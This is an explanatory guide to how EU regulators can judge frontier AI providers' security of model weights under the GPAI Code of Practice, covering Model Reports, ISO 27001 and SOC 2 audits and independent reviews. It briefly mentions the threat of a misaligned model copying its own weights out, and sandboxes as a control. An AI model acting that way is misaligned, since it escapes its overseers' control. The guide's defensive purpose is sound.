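Measure 6.2 requires signatories to put in place protections that meet their Security Goal, including those in the Code's Appendix 4. The appendix has 25 objectives in five parts and gives at least one way to achieve each objective:

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | Example of an objective | Listed way to achieve it |
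|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | Prevent unauthorised access to the network | Strong access management, such as multi-factor authentication |
| 4.2 Protection of the weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of devices and locations |
| 4.3 Access through software | 4 | Reduce the risk that weights leave the system | Limits on the rate of output |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes around models |
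| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Find gaps in network and physical access controls | Frequent red-teaming |

A provider may replace a listed method but must still achieve the objective. For example, the appendix lists storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into a computer. A provider that keeps its keys on a separate hardened device would have to explain in its Model Report why this protects them equally well.

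Some of the listed methods apply only "as appropriate". One is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while a chip processes them. A provider that doesn't use it might argue that it hasn't deviated from the list and so has nothing to justify. The AI Office should ask where a provider has relied on this phrase, because the Model Report may not show it.

The list in Appendix 4 is the same whichever attackers a provider names, so completing it is not evidence of protection against states. It may not be enough even against OC3. RAND's SL3 includes approval by several people before anyone copies the weights, but the appendix does not. If a provider's goal requires more than the appendix contains, Measure 6.2 requires the provider to do more.

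Parts 4.2 and 4.3 cover "unreleased model parameters". The glossary doesn't define "unreleased", but it almost certainly refers to weights that the provider has not published for download. The security commitment ends only when the weights are published or deleted, so the weights behind a paid chatbot are unreleased even if millions of people use it.

Measure 6.2 also lets providers introduce protections in stages as their models become more capable. A list of protections could therefore include some that are in use and others planned for a later model, so a reader needs a start date for each one.

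### The Model Report

Signatories describe all this to the AI Office in the Model Report. Measure 7.3, point 3, requires the report to contain:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the provider has implemented
- how these measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report
- a justification for each replaced method from Appendix 4

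The explanation of how the measures meet the goal is usually the most useful of these records. If a provider only lists its measures, the reader has to guess which attacker each one would stop. A good explanation starts with an attacker named in the goal, lists the routes that attacker could take to the weights, and names the controls on each route.

The same measure requires providers to describe the limitations of their *safety* measures, such as filters on a model's answers. There is no matching requirement for security. Measure 7.2 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their overall risk justification would no longer hold. One such condition could be a new flaw in the storage software. However, providers do not have to list the security weaknesses they already know about, so the AI Office would have to ask for them.

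Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report includes any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The reviewers keep control over publication. A provider must justify not having an outside evaluator test the model, but it doesn't have to explain why it had no outside security review.

Appendix 4.5 calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges its own expertise. A company with a large security team can therefore follow the Code without bringing in an outside reviewer or recording why it didn't. This is a poor rule for the most valuable models, since even excellent engineers tend to overlook the same problems twice. The AI Office can ask who decided internal expertise was adequate, when, and against which attackers.

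Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. A signatory cannot redact a passage because it contains trade secrets or because the company considers it too sensitive. The exception is narrow, but it could remove the parts about state attackers, since a government's warning about a planned intrusion, for example, may well be classified. The remaining text could then make the provider look safer or more exposed than it is. As with a formal request, the provider should name the law and describe what it left out.

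The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the report can come up to 15 business days later. In that case, the provider must send an interim report. This must include the risk justification and any changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the security description. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office knows which attackers the provider intends to stop.

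Providers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when they will release a more capable model in less than a month. Each update includes a list of changes. Comparing the Security Goal across versions is quick and can show whether a provider removed an attacker from its list as its models became more capable.

### Records the AI Office has to ask for

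Other useful records stay with the provider. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep documentation of a model's architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after its release, but it does not list security mitigations.

They do come under a looser requirement in the same measure. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management, a term the glossary defines to include security. They must also record their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or newer method. The measure sets no separate retention period for these records, and a provider need not gather them in one place until the AI Office requests them.

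The ten-year period probably doesn't apply to them, because it appears directly after the first list. If so, a provider could delete three-year-old records of who approved access to the weights without breaching the Code, even though the Commission could still fine it for a lapse from that time. The retention policy is therefore worth requesting early, along with the records.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also requires signatories to have a company-wide Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes the protections the provider would need at each level of risk and estimates when its models will reach the next level. Reading both documents together would reveal a problem if, for example, a provider expected to reach a higher level in four months but had not begun work on the protections for it.

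At least once a year, the provider must assess whether it has followed its own Framework, listing any failures to do so since the last assessment and the reasons for them. If the Framework requires two-person approval for copying weights, the assessment should list the nine days in the earlier example when engineers bypassed it. The AI Office automatically receives the Framework and its updates, but not the assessment. The assessment is one of the best documents to request because the provider has already had to look for its own failures.

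| Record | Does the AI Office receive it automatically? | Minimum retention period in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Yes, unredacted, within five business days of approval | None stated |
| Yearly assessment of the Framework | No | None stated |
| Security Goal and description of protections | Yes, in the Model Report | None stated |
| Reports of outside security reviews | Yes, if they exist and confidentiality allows | None stated |
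| Key security decisions and their justifications | Only what the Model Report includes | None stated |
| Records of serious incidents, including theft of weights | Yes, a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement | Five years |

Providers that use the Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one should also have a record of the comparison, including its date, which downloadable model was used and the test results. The Code doesn't explain how to compare the two models, but the exemption makes most sense if the provider's model is weaker in every capability that creates a systemic risk. A model that is worse overall could still be better at finding software flaws, so a thief would gain something by stealing it.

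### Attackers in the companies' published policies

Model Reports are not public in full, so outsiders rely on the policies and summaries that companies publish. The Code lets signatories remove sensitive details from these, so a published target may differ from the Security Goal the AI Office holds. Companies also revise their policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

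Anthropic's 2025 policy has the most detailed list of attackers. The policy defined the ASL-3 security standard, which the company applied to its Claude Opus 4 model. The list, as quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not include states that target Anthropic with new methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that the standard clearly defined which attackers were in and out of scope. Anthropic described the measures as protection against non-state attackers.

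In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied the standard, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard was meant to stop. According to the change log that Anthropic (2023) has kept since the policy's first version, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it cited this clarification as an example of why policies need flexibility, and attributed it to a better understanding of the threats and of its models' capabilities.

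That may be a reasonable security judgement, but the Code's definition of insider threats includes senior staff and infiltrators, with no exception for skilled insiders or those working for a state. A Security Goal copied from the 2025 policy would therefore fall short of the minimum in Measure 6.1.

The 2025 list is also no longer good evidence of Anthropic's current target, because the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers the ASL standards only in an appendix of notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists weight security among the barriers against a misaligned model, which is the insider threat from AI. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers the protection of model weights and addresses SB 53, a Californian law, and other regulatory requirements.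 The AI Office should ask Anthropic for the attackers named in that framework or in the company's Model Reports, and not rely on the better-known voluntary policy.

The other companies' 2025 policies, all among the twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, took different approaches. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels, recommending about SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracked and SL4 only for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI described security controls without naming a tier of attacker. xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state attacker. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety and security work aligns with the Code.

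| Company | Policy | Attacker or level named | Outside attacks by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders, untargeted state programmes | Only untargeted ones |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | From about SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Only at SL4 |
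| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | No tier | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attacker | Not included |

These are targets from 2025, and the companies may have raised them since, so a request should quote the version in force. Only Google DeepMind's policy set a level meant for state operations, and it did so for a capability its models had not necessarily reached. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading companies' security is broadly equivalent to SL3. This is an outside estimate, not a measurement, but it is roughly consistent with these targets. If it is correct, a provider that adds OC4 to its Security Goal will have to admit that it doesn't yet meet the goal or explain what security measures it has that its competitors lack.

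### What a non-signatory must show

Besides Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55(2) of the AI Act requires providers that have not signed to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They do not have to produce a Security Goal or Model Report, so the AI Office may start with much less information and have to ask more basic questions.

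The Code still matters for non-signatories because, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes, it informs the Commission's assessment of the methods they use instead. A non-signatory should be able to provide a statement of the attackers it plans for, a list of its protections and of every place it keeps weights, and evidence that the protections work. It also has to explain why these protections are adequate for its models' capabilities. Other laws may already have required it to document some of this. SB 53, which very likely applies to Meta, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights.

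A non-signatory can't breach Measure 6.1, but it also isn't entitled to the Code's concessions. If its model is weaker than a downloadable one, it still has to argue that little protection is adequate. If it plans for criminals but not states, it has to convince the Commission that this satisfies Article 55, though the Code's definition of a non-state attacker offers some support. For a company that intends to publish its weights, whether its security is adequate matters mainly before publication, when a thief could still get something that isn't available to everyone.

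## Reading ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

A provider that has to show its protections work will probably start by sending an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Large software companies usually have both already, because business customers want to see them. The certificate is evidence that a company manages security in an organised way, and a good SOC 2 report is evidence that particular controls worked for months. Neither provides much evidence that the company could withstand a state attacker, and both can leave out the systems that hold the model weights.

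### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the people, rules and routines a company uses to find and deal with its security risks. ISO/IEC (2022), the two standards bodies that publish it, describe its requirements as generic, so that organisations of any type or size can apply them. A company that claims conformity must meet every requirement in Clauses 4 to 10, which cover the management process, but it has much more freedom over individual controls.

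The company begins by setting the scope, which can be the whole business, one product or a single building. Staff then list the ways information within that scope could leak, change without permission or become unavailable. They estimate how likely and how harmful each event would be, and compare the results with a limit the company has set for itself. For each risk above the limit they choose a response, usually one or more controls. To check for omissions, they compare their choices with Annex A of the standard, which has 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. DQS, a certification body, describes Annex A as a list of possible controls, to which companies can add measures from other sources.

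The results go into a Statement of Applicability, which Clause 6.1.3 d) of the standard requires. It lists the controls the company considers necessary, the reasons for them, whether each one is in place, and why the company has left out any control in Annex A. The certificate doesn't list the controls, so this statement is usually more informative. A company may list a control as necessary but not yet in place, and a reader who overlooks its status could mistake a planned control for an existing one.

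An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents and decide whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, look at systems and check a sample of records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company has to correct serious failures before it gets the certificate, but a credible plan is usually enough for minor ones. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year, as Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* (2025) page describes. The certification body can withdraw the certificate early. For example, Bureau Veritas (2026) certified IBM's cloud infrastructure until October 2029 on condition that the management system continues to operate satisfactorily.

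The auditors check that the provider has assessed its risks by a consistent method and acted on the results, but they don't decide which attackers it should worry about. A provider that rates theft by a state as unlikely, or accepts the risk because stopping it would cost too much, can still conform to the standard. The Code's Security Goal has the same weakness, since there too the provider chooses which attackers to consider.

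Some certificates state limits on what they certify. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to the internet company Akamai, states that it does not imply certification of Akamai's products, processes or services.

### How an auditor produces a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, and only accounting firms can issue the reports. Each report is a long document that includes an auditor's opinion. There is no SOC 2 certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

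The auditor judges the company against the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), auditors can apply the criteria to an entire organisation or only to part of it. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which suggest what good controls might address. Controls don't have to address every point, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, provided the company and the auditor conclude that the controls materially meet the criterion. Two companies with quite different controls can therefore both get clean reports.

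Before the auditor starts, the company's management writes a description of the system's services, infrastructure, software, staff, data and boundaries. Management also signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The AICPA calls the work an "assertion-based examination" because the auditor examines what management has asserted. If the description leaves out the training cluster, the auditor has no reason to examine it.

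The company also partly sets the standard that the auditor applies. A SOC 2 opinion addresses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would meet its "service commitments and system requirements", and the commitments are mostly promises to customers. Customers of an AI company want it to protect their prompts and documents. The model weights belong to the provider, which may have promised customers nothing about them. An auditor could therefore test the protection of customer data thoroughly without examining any control specific to the weights.

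SOC 2 reports come in two types, numbered in either Roman or Arabic numerals. According to F5's *SOC 2 Type II* page, a Type I report evaluates the design of controls at a specific point in time, and a Type II report also assesses how effectively they operate over a period. In the earlier example, the software that enforces two-person approval broke down for nine days in March. An accurate Type I report dated February would describe a well-designed control, and only a Type II report covering March could reveal the breakdown.

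For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests each control by asking staff about it, watching them use it, inspecting records or repeating the control independently. Asking staff is the weakest of these methods and isn't enough by itself. The report lists every control with the test and the result, and the auditor notes any failure as an exception. A typical exception might be that 2 of 25 departing employees still had accounts after the company's deadline for removing them. Management can add a response, such as a promise to automate account removal, but the auditor normally gives no opinion on it.

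The auditor's opinion is at the front of the report. An unqualified opinion is clean, and a qualified opinion means the controls were effective except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the auditor found problems too serious and widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. Exceptions do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because the auditor may decide that another control made up for the failure. A reader who stops after the opinion could therefore miss a dozen exceptions, including some involving accounts that can access the model weights.

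SOC 2 reports give *reasonable assurance*, meaning the auditor has gathered enough evidence to state positively that the controls worked in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence but not certainty. *Limited assurance* comes from a lighter review, mostly questions and analysis, after which the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. An accountant's letter with this negative wording is weaker evidence than a SOC 2 report. Both terms describe how sure the auditor is, not how strong the controls are, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance that a weak control was applied consistently. ISO 27001 certification uses neither term.

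OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page states that the infrastructure serving its products runs on cloud providers, as is common in the industry. A company can include a supplier's controls in its own SOC 2 report, but it usually "carves out" the supplier. The report then lists the controls the company assumes the supplier has in place, such as guarding the data centre, but the auditor doesn't test them. A reader would need the supplier's own report to find out whether anyone did.

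### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors rarely check every event. Suppose a company granted access to sensitive systems 2,000 times in a year, and the auditor picks 25 of these grants at random to see whether the right manager approved them. If 5% of all grants lacked this approval, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If 1% lacked it, the chance is 0.99^25, or about 78%. In the second case, the auditor would most likely report no exceptions even though there were 20 faulty grants, any one of which could be enough to let an intruder in.

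Larger samples help, but slowly. This table gives the chance that the auditor sees no faulty grant at all:

| Share of all grants that are faulty | 25 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

An auditor who finds no faults in 25 grants can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 11%, because an 11% rate would still produce a clean sample roughly one time in twenty.

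An auditor could also easily miss the nine-day breakdown. If engineers copied weights at a steady rate all year, about 2.5% of the copies fell within those nine days, and a random sample of 25 copies would include none of them a little over half the time. The auditor would be even less likely to catch the breakdown if the emergency account's records were in another system, because its copies wouldn't be on the list the auditor samples from.

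An auditor's sample of 25 access grants is a sensible way to check whether a control usually works, which is mostly what a software buyer needs to know. But a single improper grant can be enough for an attacker to steal a model's weights. The AI Office can learn more by asking the provider to compare every access grant for its weight stores with the approval records. The provider's staff can do this with a database query and data they already have. Even if every grant matched an approval, the comparison would not reveal an attacker who had stolen a properly approved account.

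### Are the weights in scope at all?

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight business products that the company's audits cover, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API Platform, through which developers use OpenAI's models. It does not list training clusters, research networks or the places where OpenAI stores weights. The audits could still cover these as part of the infrastructure behind a listed product, and they very likely cover some copies of the weights, since the servers that answer API requests need them. But the list doesn't show whether the audits cover the systems that hold a model OpenAI is still training.

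OpenAI's pages are also inconsistent about which products its ISO 27001 certificate covers. The July list includes products such as Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare, while OpenAI elsewhere names only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The shorter list may be out of date. Either way, the certificate and its scope statement are better evidence than a web page.

Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and both types of SOC 2 report for its commercial products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which allows Texan public bodies to use Claude, gives a little more detail. It describes all API processing as taking place in a production environment that a SOC 2 Type II audit has assessed, so the weights of the released models must be in that environment when customers use them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't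 show whether the auditor tested any control over the weights, or whether the audited environment includes the clusters where Anthropic trains its next model.

Both companies also have certificates under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. Its purpose is much broader than security, so these certificates are no substitute for an ISO 27001 certificate whose scope includes the weight stores. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate covers its "AI products and models", which could easily be misread as certifying the models' security.

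The reliable way to check scope is to start from the weights. Providers that follow the Code keep a registry of every device and location where they store weights. A reader can take each entry and look for it in the ISO 27001 scope statement, in the system description of the SOC 2 report, and in the list of suppliers that the report carves out. For an invented provider with weights in four places, the result might look like this:

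| Where the weights are | ISO 27001 scope | SOC 2 system description | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers answering customer requests | Included | Included | Which tests covered accounts that can read the weights? |
| Training cluster in a rented data centre | Site not listed | Not mentioned | What other evidence exists for this cluster? |
| Backup at a cloud company | Included | Supplier carved out | Where is the cloud company's own report? |
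| Machines lent to an outside testing firm | Not listed | Not mentioned | Who checks these machines, and how? |

This provider could truthfully tell the AI Office that it has an ISO 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report, although neither covers the cluster with its newest model.

For a rented data centre, the landlord's certificate can help. Schellman, a certification body, has a 37-page list of the locations covered by the certificate of Equinix, a data-centre company, so anyone who knows a cluster's address can check whether it is included. The certificate covers how Equinix runs the building and related services. The provider's own staff usually control the servers inside, and the certificate is not evidence of who can log in to them.

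### The F5 breach

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products direct and protect network traffic for many large organisations. Its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US financial regulator in October, disclosed that a state attacker had kept long-term access to some of its systems, including those used to develop BIG-IP. The attacker had copied parts of the source code and information about security flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 had learned of the break-in on 9 August. Insurance Journal (2025), citing unnamed people, dates it to late 2023 and attributes it to Chinese state-backed hackers, an accusation a Chinese official rejected.

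F5 had several certificates and reports at the time, but they covered other products and operations. Shortly before the disclosure, F5's *ISO 27001, ISO 27017, ISO 27018* page listed its Distributed Cloud Services, a separate set of products, and its Global Support operation as certified. F5's *SOC 2 Type II* page listed Distributed Cloud, Bot Defense and Silverline, and another version of the page listed NGINX instead of Silverline. Neither version mentioned BIG-IP. Applus+ (2024) also certified Distributed Cloud in the high category of Spain's national security scheme in October 2024, when the attackers had probably been inside F5 for about a year.

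All of these documents may have been accurate, but a customer could have read every certificate carefully and learned nothing about the systems the attackers entered. F5 reported no evidence that the attackers had reached Distributed Cloud, Silverline or the NGINX source code. That doesn't show that certification protected those systems, because the attackers may only have wanted BIG-IP, and the systems also differed in ways other than certification.

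F5's later statements fit this reading. The company wrote in its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *F5, INC. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), that it hires outside firms to assess, test and certify "components" of its security programme. Its security chief admitted in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that its controls had been "uneven—strong in some places and not in others". An AI provider could well have the same pattern. F5's source code on development systems was roughly comparable to an AI company's weights on a training cluster, and companies in both industries tend to start by certifying the services they sell to customers.

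### Why certificates are still worth requesting

The F5 case is also a good argument for certificates. According to the people Insurance Journal cites, the attackers got in through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet because its staff hadn't followed the guidelines F5 gives its customers. After the breach, F5 improved the automation of its inventory and its patching (installing security fixes). Auditors for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 check ordinary security practices like these. An audit that included the development systems would have had a reasonable chance of finding the problem, although the auditor's sample could have missed it.

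State attackers have no reason to use a rare, secret technique on a company they can breach through a basic security weakness. Much of the Code's list of general protections also covers basic security, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. The AI Office can obtain an existing audit report with almost no effort, and an outside auditor has already spent weeks checking whether any of these basics are missing.

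A report that finds security failures is therefore more informative than a clean one. If an auditor found that a provider regularly left old accounts open on its weight stores, the provider can hardly claim to stop an OC4 operation. If the auditor found no problems, the provider has probably dealt with many of the easier routes to the weights, but it may or may not be able to stop OC4. An independent review designed for weight security would be better evidence of that.

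A simple comparison between certified and uncertified companies could not show how much certification reduces breaches. Companies that seek certification may already care more about security or have more worth stealing, and companies with better monitoring discover more of their own breaches. The comparison would be nearly useless for theft of model weights by states, because there are few providers and a successful thief may leave no sign.

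### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, of faking them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the firm produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then approved the reports without proper checks. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports another allegation, that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for certification firms abroad.

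Delve disputes the claims, which remain unproven. According to Inc., it attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. This is possible, since honest SOC 2 reports also share a lot of wording. But the allegations describe a real weakness, because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and readers of the report almost never see the evidence behind it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal consequences. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) argues more broadly that a report can differ greatly from a supplier's actual practices.

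The largest AI providers can afford established auditors, so wholly invented reports are probably a greater risk among their smaller suppliers, such as a new testing firm that has borrowed a copy of the weights. The reader can quickly look up whether the accounting firm has a licence and whether a recognised accreditation body supervises the certification body. A system description that would fit any software company is a bad sign, as are test results without sample sizes. The AI Office probably can't compel an auditor to answer questions, but it can ask the provider to let the auditor confirm that the report is genuine.

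### What to request beyond the certificate

An ISO 27001 certificate is often only a page or two long, and the public summary of a SOC 2 audit, called a SOC 3 report, leaves out the detailed tests and results. The documents behind them are much more useful:

| Document | What it adds | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 scope statement and list of sites | The products, teams and buildings covered | Does it include every weight store and training cluster? |
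| Statement of Applicability | Controls chosen, left out or not yet in place | Is it the version that the certificate cites? |
| Latest surveillance audit report | Failures the auditors found since certification | Has the provider corrected them? |
| Full SOC 2 Type 2 report | System description, tests, exceptions and opinion | Do any exceptions affect accounts that can reach the weights? |
| Bridge letter | Management's statement about the months since the audit period | Does it mention changes and incidents? |
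| Suppliers' SOC 2 reports and certificates | Evidence about controls the provider's auditor left out | Do they cover the right service, site and period? |

Some problems are visible from the dates alone. Companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, so a certificate for the 2013 edition is no longer current. The Statement of Applicability can also be older than the certificate. Akamai's July 2024 certificate, for example, was based on a statement from August 2023. If the provider has built a new cluster since the date of the statement, it should also send the current version.

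A supplier may rely on further suppliers that its report doesn't cover. If a cloud company rents its building, for example, its SOC 2 report may carve out the landlord's controls, and the reader then needs the landlord's report to learn who can physically reach the machines. The supplier's report will also list tasks the supplier expects its customers to do, such as removing old accounts. The AI provider is responsible for those tasks, and its own report should show that somebody tested them.

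The bridge letter is the weakest document in the table. The period a SOC 2 report covers has always ended by the time anyone reads it, and a bridge letter covers the time since. In the letter, management typically states that nothing important has changed, but the auditor neither tests nor signs this statement. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 report that covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. By early December 2026, a bridge letter would have to cover more than five months, including any changes OpenAI made after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. For those months, the AI Office would do better to request records of the changes than a letter.

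## Reading independent reviews of weight security

A certificate may not cover the systems that hold the weights. In an independent review of weight security, outside specialists examine those systems and report on how well the provider protects its weights. Such a report can be the most useful document the AI Office receives, but two of them are hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. The contract sets out what the reviewers could examine and who controls the result, so the AI Office should request it together with the report.

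### The benchmark

The result of a review depends heavily on which standard the reviewers use. Suppose one administrator can copy weights from the main cluster without anyone else's approval. Reviewers who use Appendix 4 of the Code might not object, because the appendix doesn't list approval by several people. Reviewers who use RAND's SL3 would object. Reviewers who use the provider's own security framework would object only if the provider has promised a second approver in it.

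A review of a signatory's security should be judged against the Security Goal. Appendix 4.5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to obtain assurance that their security measures "meet the Security Goal", so checking the appendix's own list is not enough. If the goal names OC4 attackers, the report should describe the routes such an attacker could take to the weights and identify which ones the reviewers examined. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments up to December 2025 and found little investment in checking whether protections are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

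RAND names an attacker for each level, but reviewers have to decide for themselves what counts as meeting it. Reviewers who conclude that a provider meets SL3 should list the evidence for each of RAND's measures. They could also compare the provider with the SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft to show what it still has to build. Meeting the draft's requirements would be less informative, since they may still change.

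### What the reviewers could see

In the least demanding kind of review, reviewers read policies and interview staff, so they would probably miss a lapse such as nine days in March when the approval software was down. To find it, they need access to the systems or at least to records from the period.

Reviewers also need to look in the right places, and their report should state which of the locations in the provider's registry of weight copies they examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well but leave its training infrastructure, weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. They also point out that developers keep many versions of their models, sometimes including custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls.

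Providers have good reason to be careful about what they share with reviewers, because a reviewer who leaves with a description of every weakness becomes a target for hackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting reviewers work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the review team. These restrictions don't make the findings less reliable.

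Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, in line with auditing standards in finance. A reader should check what a review excluded before reading its conclusions. If a report leaves out the training cluster "at the client's request", the AI Office should ask why and treat the cluster as unreviewed.

### Drafts, fixes and retests

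Reviewers usually show the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. This is fair, but it also lets the company argue for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues propose including the company's objections in the final record where appropriate. If a provider still has the draft and its comments on it, the AI Office can request both as existing records. It should also ask about reviews that the provider ended early, since a provider could otherwise commission three reviews and submit only the most favourable one.

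Companies often repair weaknesses before the final report comes out, so a clean report may describe a system that had serious problems a month earlier. That is a good outcome if the repairs worked. Suppose the reviewers discover in May that a backup administrator can read the weights, the provider announces a fix in June, and the July report marks the finding as "closed". If the reviewers tried the same route again and failed, "closed" is evidence that the fix worked, but if they only saw a repair ticket, they are repeating the provider's claim. Even a retest that confirms the fix usually covers only the route the reviewers originally found, and a slightly different one may still work.

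A review's conclusion also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. For weight security, the obvious changes are a new cluster, a new cloud supplier or a new outside partner with a copy of the weights. A report that predates such a change is still useful for the older systems.

Boards and senior managers normally see the whole report, while the public might get a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor confirm in writing that the summary is fair, and that regulators receive the full version in some cases. If confidentiality obligations limit a signatory's Model Report to a summary of the review, the AI Office will probably have to request the rest formally.

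### When the Code calls for an outside review

Appendix 4.5, point 1, lets the provider decide whether its own expertise is inadequate. Even then, it requires "regular independent external security reviews" only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and doesn't specify how often they must happen. It also sets no qualifications for the reviewers, whereas the Code requires outside evaluators of a model's capabilities to have domain expertise and their own information security procedures.

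The review is meant to validate the *effectiveness* of the security measures, which limits how generously a provider can judge its own expertise. Its staff need to be able to tell whether the protections would stop the attackers it has named. A large security team may be able to judge this for criminal groups but know much less about how an intelligence service would attack. A provider that names OC4 attackers in its goal and has never used outside reviewers should be able to explain who on its staff has the relevant experience. Some providers may well employ such people.

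### Can a paid reviewer be independent?

The Code defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. Measures including contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies must also keep the reviewer's conclusions free from the signatory's control.

The definition probably doesn't exclude everyone the provider pays, though a very strict reading would. It mentions contractual safeguards, which suggests that the drafters expected the two sides to have a contract, and few firms would do months of skilled work for nothing. "Dependence" also normally means more than receiving a fee. The better test is whether the reviewer could afford to lose the client.

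If a provider pays €1 million for a review, that is 0.5% of annual revenue for a security company that brings in €200 million, and losing the client would hardly matter. For a specialist firm with revenue of €4 million it is 25%, and several people could lose their jobs over an unwelcome conclusion. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically question a firm's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. They add that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few leading developers to work for. The Code sets no figure, so the AI Office would have to judge each case. Still, a reviewer that gets a quarter of its income from the provider looks financially dependent.

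A reviewer that charges no fee may still not be independent. A non-profit evaluator may need early access to a company's next model to continue its research, and Brundage and colleagues note that this can create pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. Depending on the arrangement, this need for access could count as "operational" dependence under the Code. A reviewer that belongs to one of the provider's large investors could also fail the independence test if the investor counts as an "associate", a term the Code's glossary doesn't define.

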